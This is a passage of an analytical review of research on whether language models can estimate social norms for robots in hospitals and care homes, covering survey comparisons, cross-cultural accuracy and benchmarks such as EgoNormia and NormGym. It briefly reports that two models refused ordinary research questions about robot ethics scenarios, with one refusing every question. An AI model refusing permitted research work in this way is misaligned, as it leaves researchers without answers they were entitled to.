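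Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, measured the "number needed to beat", which is how many people's ratings must be averaged to match GPT-4. The ratings were of English words, for example how concrete or how positive a word is. He recruited new participants, drew groups of one, two, three and so on from them, averaged each group's ratings, and checked how well these averages correlated with previously published ones. To avoid giving GPT-4 an unfair advantage, he removed people who failed an attention check or whose ratings bore almost no relation to the published ones. In the study of positive and negative words, this reduced the number of participants from 200 to 142.

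The number needed to beat was above one for all four sets of words, but in some cases it was only two. Trott measured correlation rather than distance in points, so his numbers aren't directly comparable with the six to eight above. They do show that the number varies by task, even for one model. A designer therefore can't take the figure for US everyday norms and assume that a model's answer to a question about lifts is as accurate as an estimate from six nurses.

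The comparison is with six to eight Americans on Prolific. It does not establish how models would compare with nurses on a Norwegian cancer ward, or how accurately they estimate norms in other societies.

### Asking the model again

Asking the model a thousand times instead of five doesn't make up for a low respondent equivalent, because repetition only gives a more precise estimate of the model's typical answer, with whatever error that answer contains.

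The danger is greatest with simulated respondents, because a thousand of them look like a large survey. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate it with a yes-or-no question. The true share of people answering yes is 40%, but the model's simulated people say yes 60% of the time. A researcher who didn't know this would calculate a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true share, from $k$ simulated answers:

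$$\bar{y}_k \pm z\, s_k \sqrt{C/k}$$

Here $\bar{y}_k$ is the share of yes answers, $s_k$ is their spread, $z$ sets the level of confidence, and $C$ is a number above one that widens the range to allow for the model's inaccuracy. With six or fewer simulated answers, the range is too wide to be much use. With about 18 or more, it no longer includes 40%, because extra answers narrow the range around the wrong value without reducing the error.

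Their remedy is to limit the number of simulated answers. The researcher takes a set of similar questions that real people have already answered and simulates answers to each. For every value of $k$, the researcher counts how often the model's interval misses the human average. Writing that miss rate as $G(k)$, the rule is to use

$$\hat{k} = \max\{k : G(i) \le \alpha/2 \text{ for all } i \le k\}$$

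where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses. For a 95% interval, this means stopping before the model misses on more than 2.5% of the questions. The rule halves the 5% because the human averages used for checking contain errors of their own.

For yes-or-no questions, Huang and colleagues show that $\hat{k}$ can also estimate how many human respondents the model can stand in for. In their experiments on social opinions and educational tests, this number varied considerably across models and topics.

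The method is useful because it works with any model and needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs human answers to similar questions. A designer could plausibly use the US survey to work out how many simulated Americans to trust on a new question about behavior on buses. For questions about a delivery robot on a hospital ward, somebody would first have to collect answers from people who work around such robots.

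### What models get right about robots

In the most detailed comparison for robots, Wachowiak and colleagues reran three user studies with five language models. The original studies had 186, 126 and 239 participants.

Wachowiak and colleagues showed people 16 videos of a robot in situations such as knocking a box off a table, failing to reach some crisps, or driving between two people who were talking. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the robot should apologize, explain why it did that, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment. The models got a written description of each video instead. The researchers hadn't yet published the human ratings, so no model could have seen them in training.

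In the other two studies, by de Graaf and Malle, people read short descriptions of behavior and rated how desirable, intentional and surprising each behavior was. In one description, a robot nurse gives tea to a man with high blood pressure who has asked for a second cup of coffee. Some participants read about a robot and others about a person doing the same thing.

Wachowiak and colleagues report rank correlations, which measure how far the models and people put things in the same order. A value of 1 means exactly the same order and 0 means no relationship, and the researchers call anything from 0.7 upward strong. The results for GPT-4, by far the best of the five models, were:

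| What people and GPT-4 judged | Correlation |
|---|---|
| How the robot should communicate (average of six options) | 0.82 |
| Desirability of a robot's behavior | 0.86 |
| Intentionality of a robot's behavior | 0.79 |
| Surprisingness of a robot's behavior | 0.86 |
| Robot–human difference in desirability | 0.20 |
| Robot–human difference in intentionality | 0.64 |
| Robot–human difference in surprisingness | 0.03 |

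In judging how a robot should communicate, GPT-4 agreed closely with people on when it should ask for help (a correlation of 0.94) and less closely on when it should carry on (0.66). The next best model, GPT-3.5, had an average correlation of 0.54 across the six options, and the oldest, GPT-3, gave the same score whatever the situation.

However, a high correlation, like a high R², can hide a large error. GPT-4 rated two kinds of robot comment, saying what is happening and announcing the next action, 1.8 points higher than people did on a scale from 1 to 5. It picked out the situations where people most wanted these comments, but it also gave a 4 to many situations that people rated between 1 and 3. A hospital robot programmed to speak whenever GPT-4 scored a comment at 4 or more would therefore often speak in situations that people had rated 3 or lower. GPT-4 also rated robot behavior as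 more desirable than people did, by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

The last three rows of the table matter most for robot norms. When people judged a behavior differently depending on whether a robot or a person did it, GPT-4 mostly failed to reproduce the difference. Wachowiak and colleagues explain that the models tended to give the same score in both cases. The correlation was moderate for intentionality but only 0.20 for desirability, which is closest to a norm. Noise in the human data may explain some of the weak correlation, since a difference between two averages contains the errors of both, but it can't explain why a model would give a robot and a person identical scores.

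These weak results also affect how to interpret the high correlations. The behaviors behind those correlations came from a paper in which de Graaf and Malle reported on behaviors that people judged much the same whether a person or a robot performed them. A model could do well on these even if it ignored the word "robot". The correlation of 0.86 for the desirability of robot behavior is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could estimate how people judge behavior in general, but weak evidence that it could estimate what they expect of robots in particular.

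GPT-4 did worse in two further tests. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the average correlations by 0.12 to 0.24, perhaps because these judgments depend more on intuition than logic. Replacing the written descriptions with video frames and a transcript of what was said lowered the communication result from 0.82 to 0.57. The vision version of GPT-4 described only half of the videos correctly. For example, it missed that the robot drove so close to people that they had to step out of its way, which a hospital would want a delivery robot to notice.

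### Lying and refusing

Two smaller studies from 2024 looked at cases where a robot might have good reasons not to do the obvious thing. In *What Should a Robot Do?*, Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people and six models whether a robot should lie in four situations. In the two risky ones, the robot was helping an older adult sort pills or teaching a child to swim. In the other two, it was playing a game with an older adult or a child, and could play badly on purpose or let the person break the rules.

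When the stakes were high, people and models agreed that the robot shouldn't lie, except for GPT-3.5 in one version of the swimming case. In the games, people were more willing to let the robot lose on purpose, especially when the other player was frustrated, while most of the models answered that it should play fairly. For the game with the older adult, the largest group of participants (39%) explained, in effect, that lying was always fine because the point was for the person to have fun. None of the models gave this explanation.

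GPT-4 matched the human majority most often. It disagreed in two cases, both about whether the robot should lose on purpose after the child made a poor move. GPT-4's answer was yes, while 54% of people said no when the child was calm and 52% said no when the child was frustrated. These disagreements are hardly mistakes, because with 82 participants, majorities that small could easily reverse in a new sample. Counting matches with the majority treats these cases the same as ones where nearly everyone agrees, so it hides a split that a designer would want to know about.

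Claude declined to answer the questions about the child learning to swim, and Cohere's model Coral declined every question. Rogers and colleagues asked each model only once per scenario, so their results don't show how stable the answers were.

Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, studied robots that receive commands they arguably shouldn't obey. In one of eight scenarios, a student asks a robot teacher for an exam answer. In another, a pharmacist asks a robot to dispense medication that it has already dispensed. GPT-4 ranked five possible replies: agreeing, refusing without a reason, and refusing with a reason that mentioned the robot's role, the situation, or both. It never ranked agreeing higher than fourth. Of 100 human participants, 81 also thought the robot should refuse.

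GPT-4 did much worse on the reasons. Participants chose whether the role, the situation or both together mattered most, and only 36 of the 100 chose the same answer as GPT-4. Random guessing would have matched about 33, and always answering "both", the most popular choice, would have matched 44.

Even so, 80 participants rated GPT-4's preferred reply as appropriate or highly appropriate. Their ratings depended on whether they agreed that the robot should refuse, and hardly at all on whether they would have given the same reason. Wen and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate any relevant reason, or that the robot's explanation may persuade them. If the explanation does persuade them, asking people to approve a model's answers is a weaker check than asking them for their own answers first.

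The agreement on refusing also doesn't show that GPT-4 can recognize a bad command, because the researchers wrote all eight commands as norm violations. A model that refused everything would have done just as well. The study would have needed to include some acceptable commands too. Wen and colleagues recommend language models only as a "first line of defense" for spotting commands that break norms, and advise against relying on them to explain why something is wrong.

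All three robot studies used models from 2023 or early 2024, which are now several generations old. A brief search found no replications from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up it found was *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), which had five language models fill in questionnaires about conversations from the robot's point of view, in 1,522 evaluations. The models gave valid ratings of how engaged the person was but consistently failed, across models, to rate strangeness validly. This suggests that newer models don't fix every weakness, but the study covered how an interaction felt, not what the robot should have done.

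GPT-4's results don't show the limit of what current models can do. Its trouble with video is probably the weakness least likely to remain in newer models, since it was given only about eight still frames per video. But GPT-5 had a larger error on everyday norms, so a newer model can be less accurate on the measure a designer cares about. Without a replication, nobody knows whether current models can now distinguish what people expect of a robot from what they expect of a person.

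Researchers have paid little attention to the distinction between norms for people and norms for robots. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence and found that all but eight posed problems that a human would face. Only five used anything other than text. Almost all of the 69 also pointed out the morally relevant details in advance, whereas a robot in a hospital corridor has to detect for itself that there is a patient in the bed.

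### When a machine does the same thing

People apply different norms to robots than to other people, so a model that ignores the difference could estimate those norms inaccurately. The clearest recent evidence of this difference comes from two experiments run in September and October 2025 and reported in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*.

In the first experiment, a representative sample of 1,153 people in the UK rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in the Dictator Game, where the other player has no say. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and the other half that the person had left the choice to a language model. Participants earned an extra £0.50 if a randomly chosen answer matched the most common answer in their group, so the task was to predict shared norms rather than give personal opinions. This is closer to what Strimling and colleagues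 asked of their models than an ordinary survey is.

Participants rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when a language model made them. These included the equal split, although both groups still rated it the most appropriate choice. On a four-point scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), the language model's rating was about 0.20 lower for an equal split and 0.21 lower for giving away £4. Ratings of the most generous splits, where the other player got £8 or more, did not differ significantly in the main tests.

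The second experiment, with 1,505 people in the US, used the Ultimatum Game, in which the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. Participants rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer. Whether a person or a language model rejected the offer made no significant difference to the ratings. But participants found it more appropriate to reject a generous offer when a language model made it than when a person did. The researchers suggest that people don't want a machine to be too generous with the money of the person it acts for.

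To apply this to robots, let $\mu_P(a)$ be the average rating of action $a$ when a person does it, and $\mu_R(a)$ the average when a robot does it. Then

$$\mu_R(a) = \mu_P(a) + \delta(a)$$

where $\delta(a)$ is the change in the rating that comes from the robot doing it. Strimling and colleagues showed that models estimate $\mu_P$ well for everyday behavior in the United States. A designer who uses those estimates for a robot is assuming that $\delta$ is zero or very small.

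Judging by the economic games, the error from asking about the wrong kind of actor may be too large to ignore, and could be larger than the model's error in answering. A fall of 0.20 on a scale two points wide is a tenth of the scale, or about 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with GPT-4.5's mean absolute error of 0.68. This conversion is crude because the tasks and scales differ.

In the games, $\delta$ varied with the amount of money and the role the machine played. A designer could measure it once and subtract it only if it were the same for every action. Hospital staff might accept a porter squeezing past a bed, because the porter can catch the nurse's eye and judge the gap, but object to a robot doing the same. They might also think a robot should wait in a doorway for five minutes, but never ask that of a porter. Nobody can work out these differences from ratings of human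 behavior, however accurate.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about robots, since they concerned software, and the participants all came from two rich Western countries. Earlier research is also mixed. The researchers cite a 2003 study by Sanfey and colleagues in which people reacted worse to low offers from humans than from computers. That study measured what people did, not what they considered appropriate, and its computer was much simpler than a modern language model, so both findings may be right. Either way, designers can't assume that people are always stricter with machines.

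This makes GPT-4's correlation of 0.20 for differences in desirability more serious, because that correlation directly measures how well the model estimates $\delta$. None of the robot studies reports the figures needed to calculate a respondent equivalent, so they don't show how many nurses' answers a model's estimate is worth on a question about robots. To find out, a researcher would need average ratings of a robot's actions from people who work around it on a ward, and a model's estimates of the same averages. Asking half of those people about a porter doing the same things would also show how large $\delta$ is on that ward.

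## The objection that models miss local and unwritten norms

A language model may have no way of estimating some of the norms on a ward, because it learns mostly from text and people don't write down everything they expect of each other. This objection usually concerns tacit norms, which people follow and enforce but seldom state. Norms go unstated for different reasons, though, and the objection combines three claims that need separate answers:

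- People rarely write some norms down, because everybody already knows them.
- Some norms hold only at one site.
- Some norms are hard for anyone to put into words.

In a care home, a robot that clears tables shouldn't take someone's half-full cup of tea while they are in the bathroom. Probably no handbook mentions this, but nearly everyone in any care home would agree with it. A survey will detect such a norm if someone thinks to ask about it. Free-listing is less reliable, because participants in Malle and colleagues' experiments recognized many norms they hadn't listed.

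Some norms hold only at one site. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new care-home worker, who has to learn when and how they may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. At one home, staff might leave the channel alone until a particular resident has seen the news. A national survey of care-home staff would never find this rule, but a survey at that home probably would, because anyone who works there could state it in a sentence.

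Other norms are hard to state even for the people who enforce them. Suppose a hospital robot has to make a delivery to a room where a family is sitting with a dying patient. An experienced nurse knows when to go in and when to come back later, and would notice at once if the robot got it wrong, but might not be able to give a rule. A written survey would also have trouble capturing this judgment. An item such as "the robot goes in too soon" gives away the answer, while "the robot goes in after 20 seconds" leaves out most of what the nurse would look at. A designer would have to watch the nurses, interview them about particular occasions, or let them stop a robot during a trial. Norms like this are a good reason to do fieldwork, but they don't favor a written survey over a model.

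### How text can carry norms that nobody states

Models estimate everyday norms well even though most of these norms are unwritten, which is the best reply to the claim about unwritten norms. Hardly anyone publishes rules about crying on a bus, yet the models' estimates for scenarios like this were closer to the US average ratings than almost any individual's ratings were. Strimling and colleagues conclude that language contains far more cultural knowledge than many theories of cultural evolution assume, and that a system can extract much of it without direct experience of the situations.

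Models can learn unwritten norms because text describes what happens when people break them. In a novel, a man answers his phone at a funeral and his sister glares at him. Someone on a forum complains about a colleague who clips his nails at his desk. An advice columnist explains how to apologize for bringing a dog to a dinner party. None of these texts states a general rule, but a language model trained to predict the next words will predict the glare, the complaint and the apology better if it has learned which acts bring which reactions in which places. A model trained on enough of these passages can then estimate how people would rate such acts.

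If this account is right, text should be least informative about norms that people rarely break and about breaches too dull to describe. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, suggest that people rarely state some prohibitions, such as not using a stranger's toothbrush, and that general norms like showing respect are too abstract to help. The toothbrush is probably a poor example, because people enjoy telling stories about roommates who did that. A delivery robot that parks in front of the hand sanitizer is a better example, because people would mutter and walk around it but wouldn't write about it.

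Text may also distort the norms it does carry. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human judgments of how people react to 450 norm violations. The models predicted punishment or disapproval where people expected nobody to do anything, and they matched people less well as social distance increased. One plausible reason is that people write about the time someone objected and not about the many times everyone let it go. A model that learned from such stories could make a hospital corridor, where many people are strangers, seem stricter than it is.

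### The largest errors on everyday norms

If models don't know some norms, the gaps should appear in the scenarios where they did worst. Strimling and colleagues list the ten scenarios where GPT-4.5's estimate was furthest from the US average, along with the other models' errors on the same ten. The table shows those errors converted back into estimates on the 0–9 scale.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
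|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | 7.77 | 5.69 | 7.85 | 6.52 |
| Read on a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | 7.64 | 6.67 | 3.25 | 7.52 |
| Run in one's own room | 5.15 | 8.03 | 7.14 | 7.85 | 6.22 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
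| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 5.39 | 7.85 | 8.28 | 6.85 | 7.35 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.94 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 1.25 | 8.00 |

GPT-4.5 had the smallest average error of the four models, but the selection makes it look worse than the other three. In 24 of the 30 other cells, the error is in the same direction as GPT-4.5's.

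Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models treated reading in church as a solitary and possibly disruptive activity, while people thought of hymns, prayers and scripture. That would make the item ambiguous, and GPT-5's estimate supports this, because it was too high while the other models' estimates were too low. Suppose 65% of participants pictured a hymnbook and answered 8.5 on average, and the rest pictured a novel and answered 2.5. The overall average would be 6.4, almost exactly what the survey found, but it would not describe the norm for either kind of reading. GPT-5's estimate of 8.05 would be close to the average for the hymnbook, and Claude's 2.35 would be close to the average for the novel.

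Strimling and colleagues don't explain the errors for reading in class, but the same ambiguity is likely, since a student can read the textbook or read something else under the desk. GPT-5 was almost exactly right, while Claude's estimate was 5.74 points too low, a bigger error than any of GPT-4.5's. People write about school constantly, so it is very unlikely that Claude's training text left out whether students may read in class.

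The case of mumbling at the movies is less clear. The researchers attribute the error to the negative connotations of "mumble" and to the models missing an exception, since mumbling is the most considerate way to talk to a neighbor in a cinema. All four estimates were two to three points too low, which fits a shared gap in knowledge. But the item doesn't mention a neighbor, so the models may have rated someone mumbling to himself throughout a film, which is a nuisance. Both explanations could be partly true.

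The models' error on kissing at the movies is the most likely to come from missing knowledge. All four rated it 1.5 to 3.0 points too high, and the wording is fairly clear, although a quick kiss differs from a long one. Strimling and colleagues suspect that books and films contain many romantic scenes in cinemas but rarely show how the kissing bothers people sitting nearby. Text about hospital robots may have a similar slant if manufacturers and press offices write more of it than the nurses who share lifts with the robots.

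The researchers call all these interpretations speculative, since they had no access to the models' internals. Rewriting the items would be an easier test. People and models could both rate "reading a hymnbook in church" and "reading a novel in church". If the errors disappeared, the wording was the cause. If they remained, the models probably lacked the knowledge. Robot designers have the same problem with items like "the robot waits at the door", which could mean that it waits politely to one side or blocks the way.

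### Norms for working out what someone means

A robot also needs norms to understand requests. If someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug, and one mug is clean and two have old coffee in them, the speaker probably wants the clean one. If people are clearing up after an event, the same words probably refer to the dirty ones. Abrams and colleagues built a set of written scenes called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context) to test whether language models can infer which objects a speaker means.

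The researchers first wrote 120 scenes, each with five to seven objects and an ambiguous request such as "hand me the book". They recruited 210 participants through Prolific and assigned each of them six scenes. Participants ticked the object or objects they thought the speaker meant. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the object favored by the norm received the most ticks or tied for the most. These scenes covered seven norms, such as serving with clean items and clearing up hazards first, and two conflicts between norms. A program then produced 9,000 scenes by varying details such as the type of object, and carried over the correct answers from the originals.

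GPT-4.1 did best of the 12 models, choosing the norm-favored object in 57% of scenes, compared with an average of about 44%. Adding a precise description of each scene in formal logic made little difference. Adding a list of the norms as well raised GPT-4.1's score to 99.6% and the average to about 71%. Abrams and colleagues conclude that language models don't have strong knowledge of implicit norms but can follow norms they are given.

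The human data makes this conclusion less certain. SNIC has no ordinary human accuracy score, but participants ticked only the norm-favored object in about half of their answers across the 51 scenes, ranging from 31% to 65% depending on the norm. In many of the other answers, they ticked it along with another object. Agreement between participants was slight at best, and no better than chance for several norms, even though the researchers had already dropped the 69 scenes in which people didn't favor the expected object. People could tick several objects, so their results aren't directly comparable with the models', but GPT-4.1's 57% isn't clearly worse than the human results.

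Besides supplying missing knowledge, the list of norms gave the models a strong hint about which considerations the researchers had in mind. People given the same list would probably have agreed more as well. GPT-4.1's training text must have conveyed many times that people eat from clean plates, so the model more likely had difficulty deciding that this norm, rather than another consideration, settled what the speaker meant. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, released in 2025, so the scores may well be out of date.

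### Norms in first-person video

Written scenes leave out most of what a robot's camera would record. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses first-person video, with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 clips of everyday activities. For each question, a model chooses the most appropriate next action from five options and then the best justification for it. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. A model drafted the options, two people checked each question, and the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the video.

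People chose both the official action and the official justification 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 39.8% of the time. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on 100 tasks. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms, such as misjudging which actions were sensible or prioritizing the wrong norm, and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

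*EgoNormia* also offers some evidence on norms that are hard to put into words, because the researchers gave some models a detailed written description instead of the video. GPT-4o scored 21.0% with the description and 39.8% with the video, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 30.7% and 45.3%. Rezaei and colleagues argue that language can't fully capture things like distances, emotions and movement. They may be right, but an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions, and a careful human observer might have included more of what mattered. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored higher with text (98.75%) than with images (92.5%). That test covered only five norms, and a written story probably makes the relevant act easier to pick out than a picture does.

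Some of the gap between models and people may come from the questions. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to review EgoNormia's official answers and found frequent disagreement, mostly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, for example, the official action was about cleaning up later and ignored the immediate danger from the mower. People scored 92.4%, so they can usually identify the official answer among five options, but they might have done something else without a list to choose from.

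In the NoRA benchmark, models have to propose actions themselves and give reasons based on what is visible. The 12 models tested, some from 2026, often proposed plausible actions and noticed relevant facts. They had more trouble covering the full range of reasonable actions and connecting each one to the right reasons. When two people independently annotated the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which to choose, so no model could match everyone's choice.

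Other recent results suggest that newer models still have trouble with norms in physical scenes. *EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a pilot test on 543 EgoNormia questions, each with an added option describing an action visible in the clip. Models often chose that option and their accuracy fell, which didn't happen with a random extra option. A robot with this weakness might copy what a nurse is doing when it should get out of her way. *NormAct* (2026) describes a model trained to identify the relevant norm from an image and the robot's task. One author checked its answers by hand and judged them right in 67.3% of 550 scenarios.

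Very little evidence comes from robots' own cameras. Rezaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o and people on 11 questions based on video from a robotic assistant. GPT-4o got five right after seeing similar EgoNormia examples, and people got eight, but 11 questions are too few to show much.

### Rules that hold at one site

Better training can't solve the problem of norms that hold only at one site. If a rule exists only in one care home and nobody has written about it, it won't be in the training text. A model will still return an estimate when a designer asks about that home, and the designer won't be able to tell from the number that the residents see things differently.

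A model could in principle learn such rules on the spot, as a new employee does, and the NormGym benchmark tests this. A language model controls a newcomer in a simulated place, such as a café or clothing store, where everyone is subject to a hidden rule. They might have to leave by a particular door or queue in a zigzag. The benchmark's 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, so knowing ordinary norms helps little. When anyone breaks the rule, a red X appears on them for one step. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the newcomer must complete two goals without breaking the rule.

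Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the test episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When given the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7%. Humans scored 88%, but that figure covers only half of the rules and counts only the best performance on each, so typical participants would have scored lower.

The models learned mostly from breaking the rule themselves and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol held to the false theory that agents had to stay away from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this theory, but the model dropped it only after its own move drew a penalty. A hospital robot that learned this way would have to obstruct nurses before it learned not to. Real staff are also harder to learn from than the simulation, because they don't mark every mistake immediately and may not all enforce the same rule. *Reading the Room* (2026)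 found a similar difficulty in written conversation, where even a frontier-level model was inconsistent at picking up simple community rules, such as using a smiley face in every reply.

For now, putting a site's rules in the prompt works much better than expecting a model to discover them, but the model still may not follow them reliably. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models controlling a simulated household robot and supplied the household's rules. One set of episodes follows a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year. Models tended to do worse when they had to carry out a request within safety constraints and household rules.

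Before a designer can put a site's rules in the prompt, someone has to collect them, so part of the human work returns. Official policies cover some of them, such as which lifts a robot may use, and a designer can upload those documents. Most of the others will come from conversations with staff. If each person has a probability $p$ of mentioning a given rule in an interview, and people answer independently, the probability that at least one of $n$ people mentions it is

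$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In Malle and colleagues' free-listing experiment, about one in five participants named a scene's tenth most common prescription. At that rate, 14 interviews would have a 96% chance of turning up the rule. At 20 minutes each, they would take less than five hours of staff time, far less than a full survey of the ward. But the interviews have to be repeated at every new hospital, which weakens the cost argument most for a manufacturer that wants one table of norms for all its customers. The rules also change as staff and residents come and go.

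Interviews work much less well for rules that people seldom think to mention. If only one person in 20 would bring up a rule, a designer would need 14 interviews for about an even chance of hearing it, and 59 for a 95% chance. A ward with 40 nurses has too few people for 59 interviews, and the designer would probably learn more by watching the nurses work for a few shifts.

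## The objection that model answers are too uniform

Interviews that uncover a site's own rules will also uncover disagreement among the people there. A model estimate is a single number, and critics object that such numbers make people look more alike than they are. The objection covers four problems. A model may understate how much norms differ between societies, so that a robot behaves in Riyadh much as it does in Oslo. It may give one answer for groups in the same building who want opposite things, such as the residents and staff of a care home. It may hide disagreement between individuals in the same group. And if many manufacturers build on one model, their robots may all share its mistakes, even if the model is as accurate on average as a survey.

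### Differences between societies

The best evidence on societies comes from Eriksson and colleagues, who compared four models with the 90-society survey of more than 25,000 people. For each of the survey's 150 scenarios, the models estimated the average rating in each society on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers analyzed GPT-5 first. Before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they publicly registered predictions that the models would understate differences between societies and do better on behaviors people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models.

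The measure of understatement is compression, the spread of model estimates between societies divided by the surveyed spread:

$$c = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies}}{\text{standard deviation of the survey averages across societies}}$$

Suppose three societies rate eating on a bus at −1, 0 and 1, and a model estimates −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The model has the order right but only half the difference, so the compression is 0.5. Estimates of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 would have the same compression but reverse the order. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also calculated, for each scenario, the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies. The table gives the averages over all scenarios. Its last column shows the share of a society's participants whose ratings were further from their society's averages than the model's estimates were.

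| Model | Compression | Cross-society correlation | Mean absolute error (points) | Participants it beat, average society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 58% |

All four models estimated differences between societies at less than half their surveyed size, and they were poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The results in the last column are also much weaker than the American results, where every model beat at least 98% of participants. The two studies used different models, scenarios and scales, so their results can't be compared exactly. Performance also varied widely between societies, with GPT-5.4 beating 92% of participants in one and 2% in another.

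The models' estimates differed less between countries than the survey averages did, but within a society they varied more from scenario to scenario, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. They exaggerated the contrast between, say, laughing at a party and laughing at a funeral.

A designer who learns about compression might be tempted to stretch the estimates until their spread matches the survey's. A short calculation shows why this would backfire. Take one scenario and set the surveyed spread between societies to 1. A designer who ignores the society and uses the correct worldwide average everywhere has an average squared error of 1. If the designer uses the model's estimate for each society instead, and the model has the worldwide average right, the error is

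$$1 + c^2 - 2rc$$

where $r$ is the cross-society correlation. With GPT-5's average values, this comes to 0.98, so naming the society reduces the squared error by only about 2%. Stretching the estimates to the full spread sets $c$ to 1 and raises the error to 1.46. When a model can't tell which societies are stricter, small differences do less damage than large ones. The low correlation is therefore a bigger problem for a designer than the compression.

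Those averages hide large differences between behaviors. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. If the compression were the same for every behavior, naming the society would reduce the squared error by 37% for kissing and increase it by 17% for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in what is vulgar, but they call this provisional because it rests on only 15 behaviors. The low correlation for talking is a problem for designers of hospital robots, which have to talk.

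The estimates were also more accurate in more developed societies, but this may have little to do with how much the models learned about those societies. Most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios.

### Local languages and missing labels

The prompts were in English, while most participants had answered in another language, so the English prompts may have understated how well the models can predict participants' answers. Eriksson and colleagues tested this in 16 societies with 30 of the scenarios. Prompting in the local language raised the cross-society correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed between 22% and 69% of the missing spread, but it reduced the average error by only 0.02 to 0.11 points.

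A larger spread isn't necessarily more accurate. For Claude Opus 4.6, compression rose from 0.41 to 0.82, close to the surveyed spread, but the correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. The researchers also asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Using each country's own language brought the estimated differences closer to the surveyed ones in two of the four models.

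The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia is cleaner because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so differences in translation can't explain differences in ratings. The researchers checked how closely each model's estimated differences between the two countries followed the surveyed ones. A slope of 1 would mean they matched in size and direction, and a slope of 0 would mean they were unrelated. The slopes ran from −0.02 to 0.10 with English prompts and from −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic ones, so a designer could not have relied on these models to learn how Saudi norms differ from Algerian norms.

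Leaving the society out of the prompt produces another kind of uniformity. As the corridor example showed, the unlabelled ratings mostly resembled the models' own estimates for the United States, but they were not especially close to Americans' survey answers. In a ranking of the 90 surveyed societies by how close their answers were to each model's unlabelled ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The unlabelled ratings therefore reflect the model's picture of America, and even a designer in the United States shouldn't treat them as a survey of Americans.

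### Weaknesses in the 90-society benchmark

The researchers did not weight the survey's mostly student samples to match each country's population. The typical average came from 54 ratings, but a few averages came from a single person. In defense of the samples, Eriksson and colleagues report that differences between societies on three measures of values, such as belief in God, correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those in nationally representative surveys. They also report that in the 54 societies with enough students to check, averages for students alone were almost the same as averages for all respondents.

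GPT-5 was also asked specifically about university students, in case its earlier answers had described the general population. The correlation across societies rose only from 0.28 to 0.30, so a mismatch between students and other people doesn't explain the poor result.

Careless answers are a more troubling possibility, because far more participants failed the survey's attention check in some societies than in others. Suppose attentive people in two societies would rate a behavior at 1.5, but 10% of participants in one society and 50% in the other answer at random. Random answers average about 0 on this scale, so the societies' averages would be 1.35 and 0.75, even though their attentive participants agree. A model that estimated 1.5 for both would then appear to understate a cultural difference.

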